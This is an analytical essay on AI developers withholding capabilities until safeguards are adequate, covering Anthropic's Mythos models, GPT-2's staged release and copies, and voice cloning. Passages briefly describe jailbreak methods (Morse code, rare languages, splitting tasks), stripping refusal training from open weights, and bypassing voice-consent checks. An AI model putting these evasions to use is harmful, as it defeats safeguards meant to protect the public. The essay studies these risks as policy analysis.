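# Withholding AI capabilities until safeguards are adequate

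## What it means to withhold an AI capability until safeguards are adequate

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model only to selected organisations, most of which build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, but first had to make progress on safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with new safeguards that it judged robust enough for general use.

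Conditional non-release is a developer's decision to hold back a capability it has built until a stated condition is met. This release condition usually concerns safeguards, which are measures that reduce the chance or the harm of misuse, or of unauthorised action by the model itself. The decision applies more to a capability than to a product. Anthropic, for example, held back a level of hacking skill, and two months later it sold a model that had the skill, behind a set of blocks. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. AI developers have made similar decisions about text generators, voice cloning and face recognition.

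Developers also delay releases for reasons unrelated to harm, such as bugs or a shortage of chips. In the Fable 5 announcement, for instance, Anthropic said it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough computing capacity. That is an ordinary product delay. Permanently refusing to release a capability because of the harm it could do is also different from withholding it until safeguards are adequate, since no safeguard would change the developer's decision.

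Staged release is more similar to conditional withholding. The developer releases a capability to more users or in more capable versions over time, pausing between steps to observe the effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes staged release as running over a predetermined period and gives the example of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019. A staged release follows a schedule rather than waiting for a stated condition to be met, though a developer can combine the two approaches by making each step depend on the results of the previous one. Conditional withholding can also be hard to distinguish from permanent refusal. If the condition is so vague that nobody could tell whether it has been met, the developer can withhold the capability forever or release it whenever it likes.

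### What a developer can hold back

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model has open weights if its developer has published them for anyone to download, run and alter. Many developers instead keep the weights on their own servers, and users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this arrangement as arm's-length use of a tool, in contrast to the older habit of treating AI software as information to pass around. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed systems, which outsiders may not know exist, to fully open ones, which they can download in full, including the training data.

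Each thing a developer might withhold leaves other people different ways round.

If a developer withholds the weights but sells hosted access, it can watch for misuse, patch the system and cut off users. Users can still try to trick the hosted model into misbehaving, and competitors can distil it by training their own model to imitate its outputs. The weights may also be stolen or leaked. As of December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), but leaks have happened. In 2022 Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days.

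A developer can also withhold programming access (an API) and offer only an app. This makes it harder to automate thousands of requests, and it reveals less about the model. For example, outsiders worked out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API, using a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open research collective.

Sometimes the developer withholds a single feature. OpenAI's first API for GPT-3 let customers query the model but not fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Even when the developer withholds a feature, the underlying ability may still be in the model, and a determined user can try to elicit it. A specialist supplier may also sell the same feature separately.

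A developer can also withhold only the unrestricted version of a model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and only vetted organisations could use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An outsider who wants the unrestricted version can attack the safeguards on the public version or get hold of a vetted user's account. Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully monitor whether people with gated access share their credentials or screens.

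Research findings are the hardest thing to withhold partially, because people cannot use a finding without learning it, and disclosure cannot be undone. For many of the unfixed software flaws that Mythos Preview discovered, Anthropic took the unusual step of publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that does not disclose them but lets anyone check later that Anthropic had them at the time. It planned to reveal the details after a fix was in place. In the meantime, another researcher or model could find the same flaw.

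*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the ways to get a substitute for a withheld model: independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by foreign or competing developers. Substitution occurs when users get a withheld capability from another supplier, often one with weaker safeguards. Diffusion is the wider process by which a capability spreads to developers and users beyond its first holder. A developer that withholds a model from the public may still use it itself, which is called internal deployment.

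### Safeguards on the model

The most basic safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers also run classifiers, separate AI systems that flag or block risky requests and answers. A blocked request can go to a fallback model instead of being refused. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead and the user got a notice.

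A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues list several that have worked on real models, such as writing the request in Morse code, asking in a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions spread over separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these, but people keep finding new ones, and one crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. A universal jailbreak is worse than the usual kind because it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than one narrow answer. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule these out completely, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and laborious that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. So "adequate" can hardly mean unbreakable, and each developer has to specify what weaker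 standard it means.

Classifiers also struggle to tell honest users from malicious ones. A request to find the weak points in a hospital's network looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital's security staff or from someone planning to extort the hospital. Trusted access addresses this by giving users the developer has vetted the capability with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

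Almost all of this depends on the developer keeping the weights. A classifier is a separate program, so someone who has downloaded a model can choose not to run it. Refusal training is part of the downloaded weights, but more training can undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make models resist such tampering. When people other than their inventors attacked them, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of hostile training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start seems to work for longer, in some models for thousands of steps. Even an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

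A developer also cannot take back open weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A release condition for an open-weight model can therefore only have an effect before the release. This is one reason Casper and colleagues want developers to give partial access first and watch what happens.

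### Marginal risk

How good the safeguards need to be depends partly on what people can do without the model. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. A model adds little risk if it only repeats instructions that a search engine already returns. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, and finds that existing research was too limited to show how large that risk was for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

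The answer also differs between groups of users, which Commey expresses in a formula. Suppose a release would give a group a capability worth *q*, and that without the release the group would find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it would still have no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), so the release adds an expected q × e^(−λt) to what the group would otherwise have by then. Commey's baseline assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, the release adds about 39% of *q* for these attackers and about 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get the capability, gain nearly all of *q*. Nobody has measured these rates, but the formula shows why a single figure for the marginal risk of a release can mislead.

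If marginal risk is the standard for conditional non-release, a developer's reason for waiting weakens each time a rival releases something comparable, even if nobody has built a new safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a related "boiling frog" problem, in which each release may add only a little risk to the one before, but the sum may be a technology that no one would have accepted in one step. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first and only then comparing increments. That seems right in principle, but it needs a measure of total risk that does not exist for most of these threats. Even the simpler comparison of increments is rare. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools, and a comparison on release day misses the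 effects of any further training by users.

### Safeguards in the world

Safeguards on a model change what one supplier's system will do, and for whom, while safeguards in the wider world change what a person can achieve with any system. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the patch, a model that can find the flaw is no use to an attacker, whichever company made the model and whether or not its classifiers still work. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and legislatures can pass laws on impersonation or on police use of face recognition. Bengio and colleagues call the general aim societal resilience. They also include measures that help after an attack, such as offline backups that let a company rebuild its systems without paying a ransom.

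The great advantage of these safeguards is that they keep working after a capability spreads, but a developer cannot supply them alone. By early June 2026 the organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching them, much of which falls to other people. A release condition that depends on patches, laws or public awareness can therefore stay unmet for years through no fault of the developer, and it may be unclear who decides when it has been met. There is also little evidence so far on how well most of these measures work against AI-assisted harm. Interest in them is growing nonetheless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes societal resilience a fourth area of research, alongside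 risk assessment, safer development and control after deployment, partly because preventing misuse of open-weight models is difficult.

### From discovery to release

Cases of conditional non-release tend to follow the same course. Developers or outside testers find that a model has a worrying capability. Since 2023, many companies have had a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each level of capability requires. A level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold. The developer states a condition for release, which may be more or less definite. Someone builds the safeguards and someone tests them, and the results often appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Then a person or body, such as the company's leadership or a government, decides whether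 to release the capability. It may or may not spread afterwards, and it may well spread before the decision if a rival releases it first.

| Date | Who held back | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | Google and others | Face recognition |
| 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2, a text generator |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Voice Engine, a voice-cloning model |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview and models of its class |
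| June to July 2026 | Anthropic, on US government orders | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after their release |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Delayed releases |

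## What a checkable release condition contains, and how GPT-2 measured up

Suppose a company has built a model that writes unusually effective phishing emails. It announces: "We will release this model once we are confident that appropriate safeguards are in place." Nobody outside the company could ever show that it had broken this promise, because only the company knows how confident it is. Now suppose it had announced this instead (both announcements are fictional):

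> Our model writes phishing emails that fool one office worker in five. We will release it once a filter blocks at least 98% of the phishing requests in a set of 2,000 written by an outside laboratory, while blocking no more than 1% of ordinary requests for marketing emails. The laboratory will publish the results. Our safety committee will then decide and publish its reasons. We will review this condition on 1 March, whether or not the filter has passed. If another company releases an equally capable model first, we will say within 30 days whether the condition still applies.

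The second announcement specifies five things that the first does not: the capability at issue, the safeguard required, a test with a pass mark, who decides, and a review date with a rule for what happens if a rival releases first.

Because the company has named phishing, it can't meet the condition by protecting against hate speech instead. It also can't quietly delay release by raising a new concern each time it resolves an old one. Naming the filter rules out weaker substitutes. Under the vague wording, a warning in the terms of use might count as an appropriate safeguard. With a filter, security researchers can check that it exists and try to get past it.

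The pass mark matters most because, without one, the company could call a filter that stops 70% of phishing requests adequate whenever it wanted to launch. The example needs two numbers because a filter that blocked every request would score 100% on the first but make the product useless.

Knowing who decides shows whether the people judging the results also gain from the launch, though not whether the filter works. If the committee releases a model that failed its test, outsiders know whom to ask for an explanation. If the developer says nothing by the review date, it has broken its commitment. When a rival's release lowers the marginal risk, the developer will be tempted to drop its condition. That may be reasonable, but a rule written in advance lets people tell whether the developer met the condition or abandoned it.

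A precise condition is hard to set early on, when a developer may not know enough to choose a sensible pass mark and may be worrying about the wrong harm. The company above might learn after a month that fake job adverts are the bigger problem. It would then have to revise its condition in public and explain why, which is awkward, but the revised condition would be far easier to check than a promise to wait until it is confident. Developers can now settle some of this in advance with capability thresholds, but OpenAI had none in 2019.

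### Four stages in nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a few lines, it could continue them for a page or more. Getting a good sample often took a few tries, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water, but no earlier system had produced general text of this quality. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses that the company could imagine: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code.

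OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to talk. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but did not say what would have to change before it released the rest.

OpenAI had mixed motives for withholding GPT-2, according to *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which is based partly on anonymous interviews. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people urging the company not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron said that withholding it was also "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing publication norms before more dangerous models arrived. OpenAI also worried that others would frame the subject first.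 In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned generating "realistic, long articles" as an exciting application of their own work.

Many researchers objected. Some called the announcement a publicity stunt, and others complained that journalists got to try the model before scientists did.

In May OpenAI described its plan as a staged release for the first time. The sizes below are numbers of parameters, or individual weights. (OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller models.)

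| Date in 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

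For the May release, OpenAI said it had considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others would replicate the models, what uses it had seen, the demand for good uses, and the views of outside experts. It did not say how it weighed these factors or what result would have stopped the release. It hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would "give us the confidence" to publish the larger versions. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the last version within a few months, though a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change that plan.

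That August statement is the closest OpenAI came to a release condition. It made release the default unless there was evidence of harm, whereas in February OpenAI had withheld the model because of harm it might cause.

GPT-2's release condition had the first of the five parts and half of the last. OpenAI named the harms, but it required no particular safeguard, set no pass mark, and did not say which person or body would decide. It set a review date, which it missed by less than a week, but had no rule for what to do if a rival released first. There was little precedent to copy. In OpenAI's final report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) admitted that weighing harms and benefits before publication had been difficult and called for proper decision-making frameworks.

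### What the partners found

Four outside groups studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. Under an agreement OpenAI drew up, partners had to send the company any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without its written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but the outsiders best placed to contradict the company still needed its permission to publish.

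Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the study for Cornell University. In early experiments they picked the model's better fake news stories by hand, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. They then tested stories that no one had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a scale of 1 to 10, mean credibility was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected their story was fake news, but none said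 they thought a machine had written it.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing. The models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary and mostly stayed consistent with its views, although the white supremacist one attacked Christianity for a while before returning to Islam. The centre also found that the detector released with Grover, a GPT-2-like fake news generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, missed most of the extremist text.

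Of the other two partners, the University of Oregon was studying bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying the detection of text from further-trained models. Both projects were still in progress when OpenAI released the full model.

### The grounds for full release

OpenAI listed five findings with the November release, and only two favour publishing the model. The small gap in the Cornell scores suggested that the largest version added little to the one already public, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The other three were warnings that extremists could adapt the model, that detection was hard, and that the field had no standards for studying bias. The full report also mentions good uses people had found for the smaller versions, including code completion and grammar correction.

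The Cornell argument depends heavily on the baseline. The same study found a bigger increase in how convincing the text was between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million version in August, before the study was complete. The largest model was significantly more convincing than the version that was public in May, so comparing each release only with the previous one can miss the cumulative increase.

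OpenAI based its misuse finding largely on monitoring public forums, including sites with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, especially after the press coverage in February, but OpenAI found no malicious code being shared and very few explicit plans. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They also acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss states and sophisticated criminals, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI was also looking mainly for people who discussed or built tools, so it would have had much more trouble noticing someone who only posted the model's output, since nobody could reliably recognise the text.

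### Was detection ever a condition?

In August OpenAI wrote that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on a variety of generated text, and that existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. In November it released the full model with a detector that was about 95% accurate. It said this was not good enough to use without other evidence such as metadata and human judgment.

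OpenAI never made detection a condition of release, so it did not break a promise by releasing the model without an adequate detector. In February it did not mention detectors. In May it listed detection as one of three research areas that it hoped would give it confidence. In August it gave a figure for what a working detector would need, but said in the same post that it expected to release the model within months. OpenAI had described an adequate safeguard, knew that it did not have one, and released the model anyway. If it had required a detector to meet the August figure before release, the largest GPT-2 would have stayed private for much longer.

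The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy is much larger than it sounds. Suppose a social network gets a million posts a day, machines write 10,000 of them (1%), and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text. The detector catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human posts (5%). Humans wrote about five in six of the 59,000 posts it flags.

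In general, if machines write a share *p* of the posts and the detector is right with probability *a* on either kind, the share of its flags that are correct is *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)). For the same million posts:

| Accuracy | Machine posts caught | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

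If machines wrote only 0.1% of the posts, under 2% of the posts flagged by the 95%-accurate detector would be machine-written. Even at 99.9% accuracy, half the flags would be false alarms. OpenAI's test doesn't show this problem because it used 5,000 human texts and 5,000 machine texts, and with an even split about 95% of the flags are correct.

The test also favored the detector in other ways. The passages were roughly 350 words long, and accuracy fell on shorter ones. Accuracy also depended on how the model picked its words, a setting that an attacker can choose. When OpenAI trained a detector on text generated with one setting and tested it on text generated with another, some combinations did hardly better than guessing.

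A platform can, however, judge an account by many posts instead of one. The Middlebury researchers pointed out that Grover's detector almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. If such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, an expert has good reason to suspect the account. This safeguard is more modest than the one OpenAI described in August, and a developer could have written a reasonable release condition around it.

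By November OpenAI was also arguing that releasing the weights would help researchers detect GPT-2's output. This argument has some merit, since researchers with the weights can generate text in whatever way an attacker might. But researchers already had some text to train detectors on, because OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May.

### The copies

In August, while it was still deciding on release, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. VentureBeat reported the number as five. OpenAI did not list the groups or say how good their copies were. Students made the two best-documented attempts.

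Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had copied the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that the work took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google provided the main computing power free through a programme for researchers, and Leahy told Shevlane it was worth around $43,000. He planned to publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". This release condition had a date and a named decision-maker, which was more than OpenAI had offered.

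The copy performed much worse than GPT-2, scoring 43.79 against 18.67 on a standard test of text prediction where lower is better. In an *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that the copy was probably less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had published, although he thought he knew how to fix it. He still decided not to release it. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not convinced him. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, his account of the decision, he changed his mind because of an argument from Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Shlegeris argued that GPT-2 itself mattered less than the habit of respecting other researchers' safety concerns, which the field would need once someone built something truly dangerous.

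On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of a full-size copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that the copy scored about as well as the original on most tests, and estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Shevlane judged it slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest. The whole project used about $500,000 of free Google computing, most of it on experiments that did not improve the result. Gokaslan thought a patient person could copy the model for under $10,000. The students had no previous experience in language modelling, and they argued that if they could copy GPT-2, so could many others.

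In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer towards a chosen style. The Grover team published the largest version of its model the same month, arguing that similar models were already public. Other organisations held back. The AI company Hugging Face followed OpenAI's schedule, as did AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm that thought the danger was exaggerated. Nvidia published the code for a model five times the size of GPT-2, but not the weights. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed public access to a comparable model by four to seven months.

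In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models, but said it had kept to its original plan to give the field a complete test case. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models did contribute to the decision. It was not improper to consider this, and OpenAI had listed likely replication among its considerations in May. But OpenAI had no rule for how rivals' releases would affect its own, so outsiders could not tell how far it released the model because it was satisfied that the model was safe, and how far because it had concluded that waiting was pointless.

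### The argument in 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI gave a new account of the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred to release systems and learn from how people used them.

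Miles Brundage, who had worked on the 2019 release and later left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes his reply that the release was "100% consistent" with the newer approach, since OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought OpenAI was implying that concerns are alarmist unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality" for advanced systems.

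The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage about the motive. OpenAI's stated fears were about spam and fake news. Cameron spoke of preparing for later models because progress was fast and getting faster, a reason that does not require a jump. But "100% consistent" is an overstatement. In February OpenAI did not promise any further stages, and it did not describe the process as staged release until three months later. The burden of proof had also begun to shift long before 2025, since by August 2019 OpenAI was planning to release the full model unless evidence of harm emerged.

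Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, was more self-critical. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his view that people who forecast AI harms are often right about what will happen but often wrong about when, on what scale and how severely. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned against concluding only that OpenAI had looked silly. He argued that when a technology improves exponentially, people unwilling to act too early will act too late.

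The GPT-2 release doesn't settle this argument, because OpenAI never said how much misuse it expected, or by when. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the model was never dangerous, or that nine months gave people enough time to prepare.

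## Voice cloning and face recognition, where release waited on laws and public readiness

Developers of voice cloning and face recognition have often waited for changes they could not make themselves, such as a national law, a new way for banks to identify customers, or public awareness that a familiar voice on the phone may be fake. By contrast, OpenAI could in principle have built the detector it described for GPT-2.

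A bank that stops accepting voices as passwords protects its customers from all voice-cloning services at once, but it has no reason to plan that change around one developer's release schedule.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. The model can read any text aloud in a person's voice, using a 15-second recording of them speaking. A small group of partners had been testing it since late 2023. Doctors at Lifespan, a US health system, used a video from a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Another partner, Dimagi, used the model to coach community health workers in Swahili and Sheng, an informal mixed language spoken in Kenya.

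*OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices* (Edwards, 2024) reports that OpenAI had planned a pilot programme that developers could sign up for, but scaled back after thinking more about the ethics. It chose instead "to preview but not widely release this technology at this time", and noted that the risks were especially pressing in an election year.

OpenAI encouraged four changes in the wider world:

- an end to voice-based authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information
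- policies to protect people's voices
- public education about what AI can do, including deception
- faster development and adoption of ways to trace where audio and video come from

OpenAI never promised to wait for anything on this list before release. It said only that it would make "a more informed decision about whether and how to deploy" after its conversations and small tests. It was more definite that any broad deployment of the technology should have both a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

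On the five-part test, OpenAI named the capability and two safeguards, but did not say what standard the safeguards had to meet, who would decide, when it would review the decision, or how it would respond to rivals. Rivals mattered a great deal here because several were already selling the same capability.

The model itself was already in wide use. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) dates it to late 2022. OpenAI began using it for ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023 and added it to a text-to-speech API with six preset voices that November. Professional actors had recorded a 15-second sample for each preset.

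This surprised the developer Simon Willison, who wrote in a note on the post that he had assumed OpenAI trained its flagship voices on much longer recordings. OpenAI doesn't train the model further for each speaker. The model starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step until it resembles the way the person in the sample would say the text. It therefore makes a preset voice the same way it would make a clone of your neighbour's voice, using a different sample. OpenAI sold speech in the preset voices to everyone and withheld only the customer's ability to choose the sample.

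Offering only six preset voices, recorded by hired actors, lets a blog have its posts read aloud without letting users impersonate a neighbour. OpenAI also limited the audio output of GPT-4o, its next model with built-in speech, to preset voices. Withholding voice cloning in this way mainly disadvantaged people who needed a particular voice, such as patients losing their own.

### Custom Voices

By the time OpenAI released its next speech models in 2025, it was planning to support custom voices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new AI voice models with customizable speaking styles*. On 22 December 2025 it announced broader access to its Custom Voices product. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) presented this mostly as a way for companies to speak to customers in a distinctive brand voice. To keep the technology safe, OpenAI limited it to "eligible customers",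 who had to go through its sales team.

The product has the first of the two safeguards from 2024. According to OpenAI's current documentation, the speaker has to record a set phrase, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and consent to its use. The recording fails if the speaker departs from the script. The customer then uploads a sample of up to 60 seconds, which must match the voice in the consent recording. Each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way.

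The documentation doesn't mention a no-go list, though OpenAI may use one without disclosing it. Vetting customers partly serves the same purpose, since a company with a sales contract is less likely to clone a public figure's voice. Anyone with API access can also create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI tells these users not to ask for an imitation of a named person.

The four wider changes were much less complete. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, as quoted in Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). Five months later OpenAI widened access to cloning. Two months after that, many banks still offered voice verification and called it secure, according to Scamicide's *Banks Are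 Wrong* (2026). BISI's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* lists the UK tax authority and major retail banks among its users.

Some banks are adding checks instead of dropping voice authentication. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes combining a voice with a PIN or a security question. This addresses much of OpenAI's concern, because a cloned voice alone no longer gives access to the account, but OpenAI asked for voice authentication to be phased out. Synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), though they had still not reached every part of the industry.

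Lawmakers in some US states did more. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice against unauthorised AI imitation, became law about a week before OpenAI's announcement, and Pennsylvania and Washington have passed laws against digital forgery. Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) pointed out that no federal law specifically banned cloning someone's voice without consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had prohibited impersonating government officials and businesses, but this did not cover scammers who pose as a victim's relative, as those who phone grandparents usually do.

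Public awareness is harder to judge. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, but that figure includes scams that don't use AI, and people may have become warier while the scams got better. Generated audio can only sometimes be traced. OpenAI tells customers to preserve any watermarks in the audio they generate, but some newer services don't add one.

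OpenAI sold the capability while most of the changes it had asked for were unfinished, though this broke no promise. In effect, it stopped waiting for the public to be ready and relied on choosing its customers, which it could do by itself. That seems a sensible trade for brand voices, but OpenAI could have offered much the same arrangement in 2024.

### What rivals sold in the meantime

In January 2024, two months before OpenAI's announcement, phone calls in a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary election. The calls showed that good cloning tools were already on the market. That May the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American non-profit, tried to make six popular tools imitate eight politicians, including Biden and Kamala Harris. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the center found the tools "wide-open to abuse in elections".

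For a March 2025 assessment of safeguards against cloning private people's voices, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with products from six companies. It summarised the assessment in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

| Company | What the user had to do | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick a box, or make a similar statement, claiming the right to clone the voice | No technical barrier |
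| Resemble AI | Record the voice in real time | Testers got past it by playing a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Somewhat effective |

Reporters differed in how they described the best of these checks, Descript's. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) cited Consumer Reports' view that users could easily bypass it. NBC Miami described the statement Descript requires as difficult to fake except by cloning the voice with another service. I think these descriptions amount to the same thing, because other cloning services were easy to find in 2025.

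The same weakness affects OpenAI's product. Its consent phrase is public, and its documentation describes matching two recordings but not checking that a living person made either one. Someone who cloned a voice with a less careful company's tool could have the clone recite the phrase, then submit more cloned speech as the sample. OpenAI's consent check therefore depends partly on its competitors' safeguards, so vetting customers is the more important barrier.

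Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the Consumer Reports study was small and relied partly on information from the companies, not all of which replied. Its finding about four of six products therefore can't be generalized to two-thirds of the market. But even one successful clone shows that a tick-box does not prevent cloning.

Speechify, one of the four companies, showed little sign of improvement. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, describes new tests of its service. Speechify now asked the speaker to read out a script, but it did not check the words, and a user could upload an audio file instead. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to repeat the New Hampshire message. Cloning was available on a plan advertised at $19 a month and needed as little as five seconds of audio. The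 complaint was written to persuade attorneys general and the FTC to act, but anyone with a subscription could repeat its tests.

The problem is not confined to American companies. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) tested commercial cloning services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, and found that they needed only an audio upload to copy a speaker. The paper describes a defence in which speakers alter a recording before publishing it, so that cloning systems learn the wrong voice. On the three services, the defence reduced the average similarity between clone and speaker from 0.689 to 0.203. Speakers can use it without the supplier's cooperation, but it doesn't protect recordings that are already online.

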